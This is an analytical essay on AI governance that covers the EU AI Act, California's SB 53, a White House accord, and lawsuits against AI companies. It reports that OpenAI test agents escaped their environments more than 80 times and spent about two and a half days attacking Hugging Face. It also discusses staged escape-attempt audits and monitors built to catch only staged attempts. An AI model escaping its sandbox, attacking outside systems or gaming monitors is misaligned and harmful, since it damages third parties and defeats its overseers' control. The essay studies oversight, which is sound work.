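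The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to comply with the Act.

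The European Commission's AI Office receives signatories' safety reports, which can be more detailed than anything the public sees. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a full year, 3% would be about $2 billion. Under the Act as adopted, this power began in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the threat of a fine changes what developers do.

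The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here just means AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

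The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

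Stan points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, and the auditor works for the company it audits. Like the 2023 White House commitments, on which companies averaged 53%, the accord has no penalty. It could still have an effect if the new staff and auditors take their jobs more seriously than the companies expected, as the recruits did at the government agency Tilcsik studied.

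| | What binds | Who checks | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The duty to publish a framework and follow it | California's attorney general | The framework, reports on released models and anonymized yearly incident summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code | The AI Act behind it; signing is voluntary | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries in some cases | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
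| White House accord | Nothing | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | Nothing the five commitments require, except a timeline | None |

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that criticized Anthropic's thin legal framework, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The earliest accusation concerned safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In that dispute, OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

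Ambiguous wording helps a company under SB 53. The company can choose the reading of its own text that is easier to meet, and if that reading is reasonable, the law's exemption for good-faith statements makes it harder to show that the company misled anyone about complying.

A later accusation depends less on interpretation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to satisfy the law. The framework committed OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

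OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, one of the four dangers in the new one. The omission is conspicuous because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, though it didn't say so. As far as is publicly known, California hasn't fined OpenAI under SB 53 or taken a position on the accusations.

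The four dangers in OpenAI's framework are the same four that the EU code names, so OpenAI probably wrote it partly for European regulators. SB 53 made following the framework a legal duty in California. A law like this can make a symbolic policy matter, but it also gives companies a reason to put less in their policies. If OpenAI had left the tiers out, the Midas Project couldn't have accused it of failing to publish them. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

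### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The broadcaster KQED reports that the models involved included one OpenAI hadn't released. SB 53 gives the public little information about such models because the state keeps the summaries of companies' internal risk assessments confidential.

The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI also paused its frontier training that month, so the episode seems to have affected both what it said and what it did. It is hard to know how much public exposure contributed, since an accident this serious might have alarmed OpenAI's leaders even if nobody else had heard about it.

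California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state seeks an injunction as well as penalties, so a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

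California's suit against OpenAI is largely about a gap between what the company said and what it did. The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models in secure, constantly monitored environments, while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state still has to prove its accusations in court.

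Investigators with legal powers can learn things that readers of a safety framework can't. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI withheld details of other incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI mostly answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Even a government with subpoena power may therefore have to sue to learn whether a company did what it said.

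### When a warning becomes evidence

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI could destroy humanity. Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) mentions two such warnings, Amodei's one-in-four estimate and a 2023 remark by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

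The nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The nonprofits also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work, presumably to show that they have been harmed and are entitled to sue.

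The leaders' warnings help the nonprofits show that the companies knew about the danger, but not that building the technology is illegal, which is likely to be harder to prove. The companies didn't immediately comment. By 13 November, none had filed a response and no court had ruled.

The suit makes candid talk riskier. A cautious lawyer might now advise a chief executive to stop publicly estimating the chance of catastrophe. If many executives took this advice, the public would lose information, and critics would lose the leverage that Fairfax thinks even hypocritical statements give them.

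But silence wouldn't protect a company completely. The nonprofits also rely on actual attacks, and they sued Meta, whose leaders aren't known for warning of extinction. Reassuring the public is risky too, since California is suing OpenAI for allegedly overstating how safely it tests its models. The state also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the state's claim that OpenAI should have foreseen one. Legally, a company may be safest if it neither warns nor reassures the public, although it would still have to tell investors about serious risks.

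So far, the suit hasn't silenced the companies' leaders. On 30 November, eighteen days after the nonprofits sued, Amodei and Altman both published essays asking for limits on AI. They may speak more carefully if a judge lets the case go ahead.

The nonprofits are also asking for a restraint that applies to several rivals at once, which the companies say they want. The companies could still oppose it without contradicting themselves, because Amodei asked for a slower pace, not a halt, and a California court can't stop developers in China. They would be more convincing if they also told the court what shared restraint they would accept.

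### Restraint that no policy requires

Most research on decoupling assumes that outsiders can't see what an organization does. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) argues that when outsiders can see a practice, organizations avoid writing formal policies to support it. Outsiders expect less of an organization that has no policy, and it remains free to change or drop the practice later.

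Desai tested this idea on community policing in American law enforcement agencies. Agencies that used a practice more often were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but less so where they faced many competing pressures. Desai found no sign that powerful outsiders could push agencies into adopting policies as the practices became more common.

Police departments are very different from AI companies, but Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it delayed a model, months after dropping its promise to pause. Its practice differed from its policy because it did more than it had promised. However, rivals, legislators and Anthropic's own staff can't count on it to do so again.

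Anthropic may have good reasons to avoid binding itself years in advance, as Karnofsky argues. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company avoids such commitments because it wants to keep learning or because it doesn't want to be caught breaking a promise.

SB 53 may strengthen the incentive Desai describes, because it penalizes companies for breaking written rules but not for abandoning unwritten habits. Legislators could weaken that incentive by setting minimum standards that every framework must meet.

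### The governance inversion hypothesis

Frimpong (2026) suggests in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that more regulation could leave an organization with less control over its AI systems. This goes further than decoupling, because the oversight itself would weaken control. Frimpong developed the hypothesis from earlier research and hasn't tested it.

Frimpong focuses mainly on organizations that use AI in regulated fields such as banking and health care. Suppose a bank's lending model starts rejecting good applicants. Engineers run the model, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers handle liability and another team manages the data. Each new regulation adds more people, until nobody is sure who may switch the model off. Some of them can only advise. The bank may also have bought the model from a supplier that won't let the bank inspect it. In an emergency, people with overlapping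 duties wait for one another while the model keeps rejecting applicants.

Frontier AI developers build their own models, so they depend less on outside suppliers, but the other problems could affect them. The accord will give each company a monitoring team, an auditor and a board committee, in addition to its existing safety staff. None of the five commitments gives any of these groups the power to stop a model.

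One could test Frimpong's hypothesis by comparing how quickly a company shuts down misbehaving agents before and after it adds layers of oversight. If shutdowns took two hours before and six hours after in similar incidents, that would support the hypothesis. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't support it, because California blames the attack on too little oversight.

Frimpong recommends that oversight staff have clear authority to pause a system and the technical access they need to know when they should. A company could grant both without waiting for a new law, though Frimpong does not oppose regulation.

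### Promises that are harder to decouple

A company will find it harder to promise one thing and do another if the terms are precise, a named outsider checks compliance, the results are public and breaking the promise has serious consequences. Precision alone achieves little. xAI set an exact limit on lying but still released a model that exceeded it. An outside checker with the authority to interpret the limit could have settled before the release whether it covered coding models.

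An auditor should not depend on the company it audits for future business, because hoping to be hired again gives it a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor instead and bill the company.

Publishing results may help even without a penalty, as the reporting rule for share buybacks suggests. Any penalty has to be larger than what the company gains by breaking its word. A company that would earn $100 million by launching a month early has little reason to wait if it risks only a $1 million fine.

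The accord's promise to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" has almost none of these features. A stronger version might require an auditor chosen by the government to stage 100 escape attempts before a company uses a new model internally. The company's monitoring would have to catch at least 95 of them within ten minutes. The auditor would publish the result within two weeks, and the company couldn't use the model until it passed.

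Even a promise this precise could lead to means-ends decoupling. Engineers might build monitoring that catches the staged attempts but misses real ones, much as the charity's Asian office counted toilets. To make this harder, the auditor could change the attempts each time without warning the company, and say publicly if the test no longer measured the danger.
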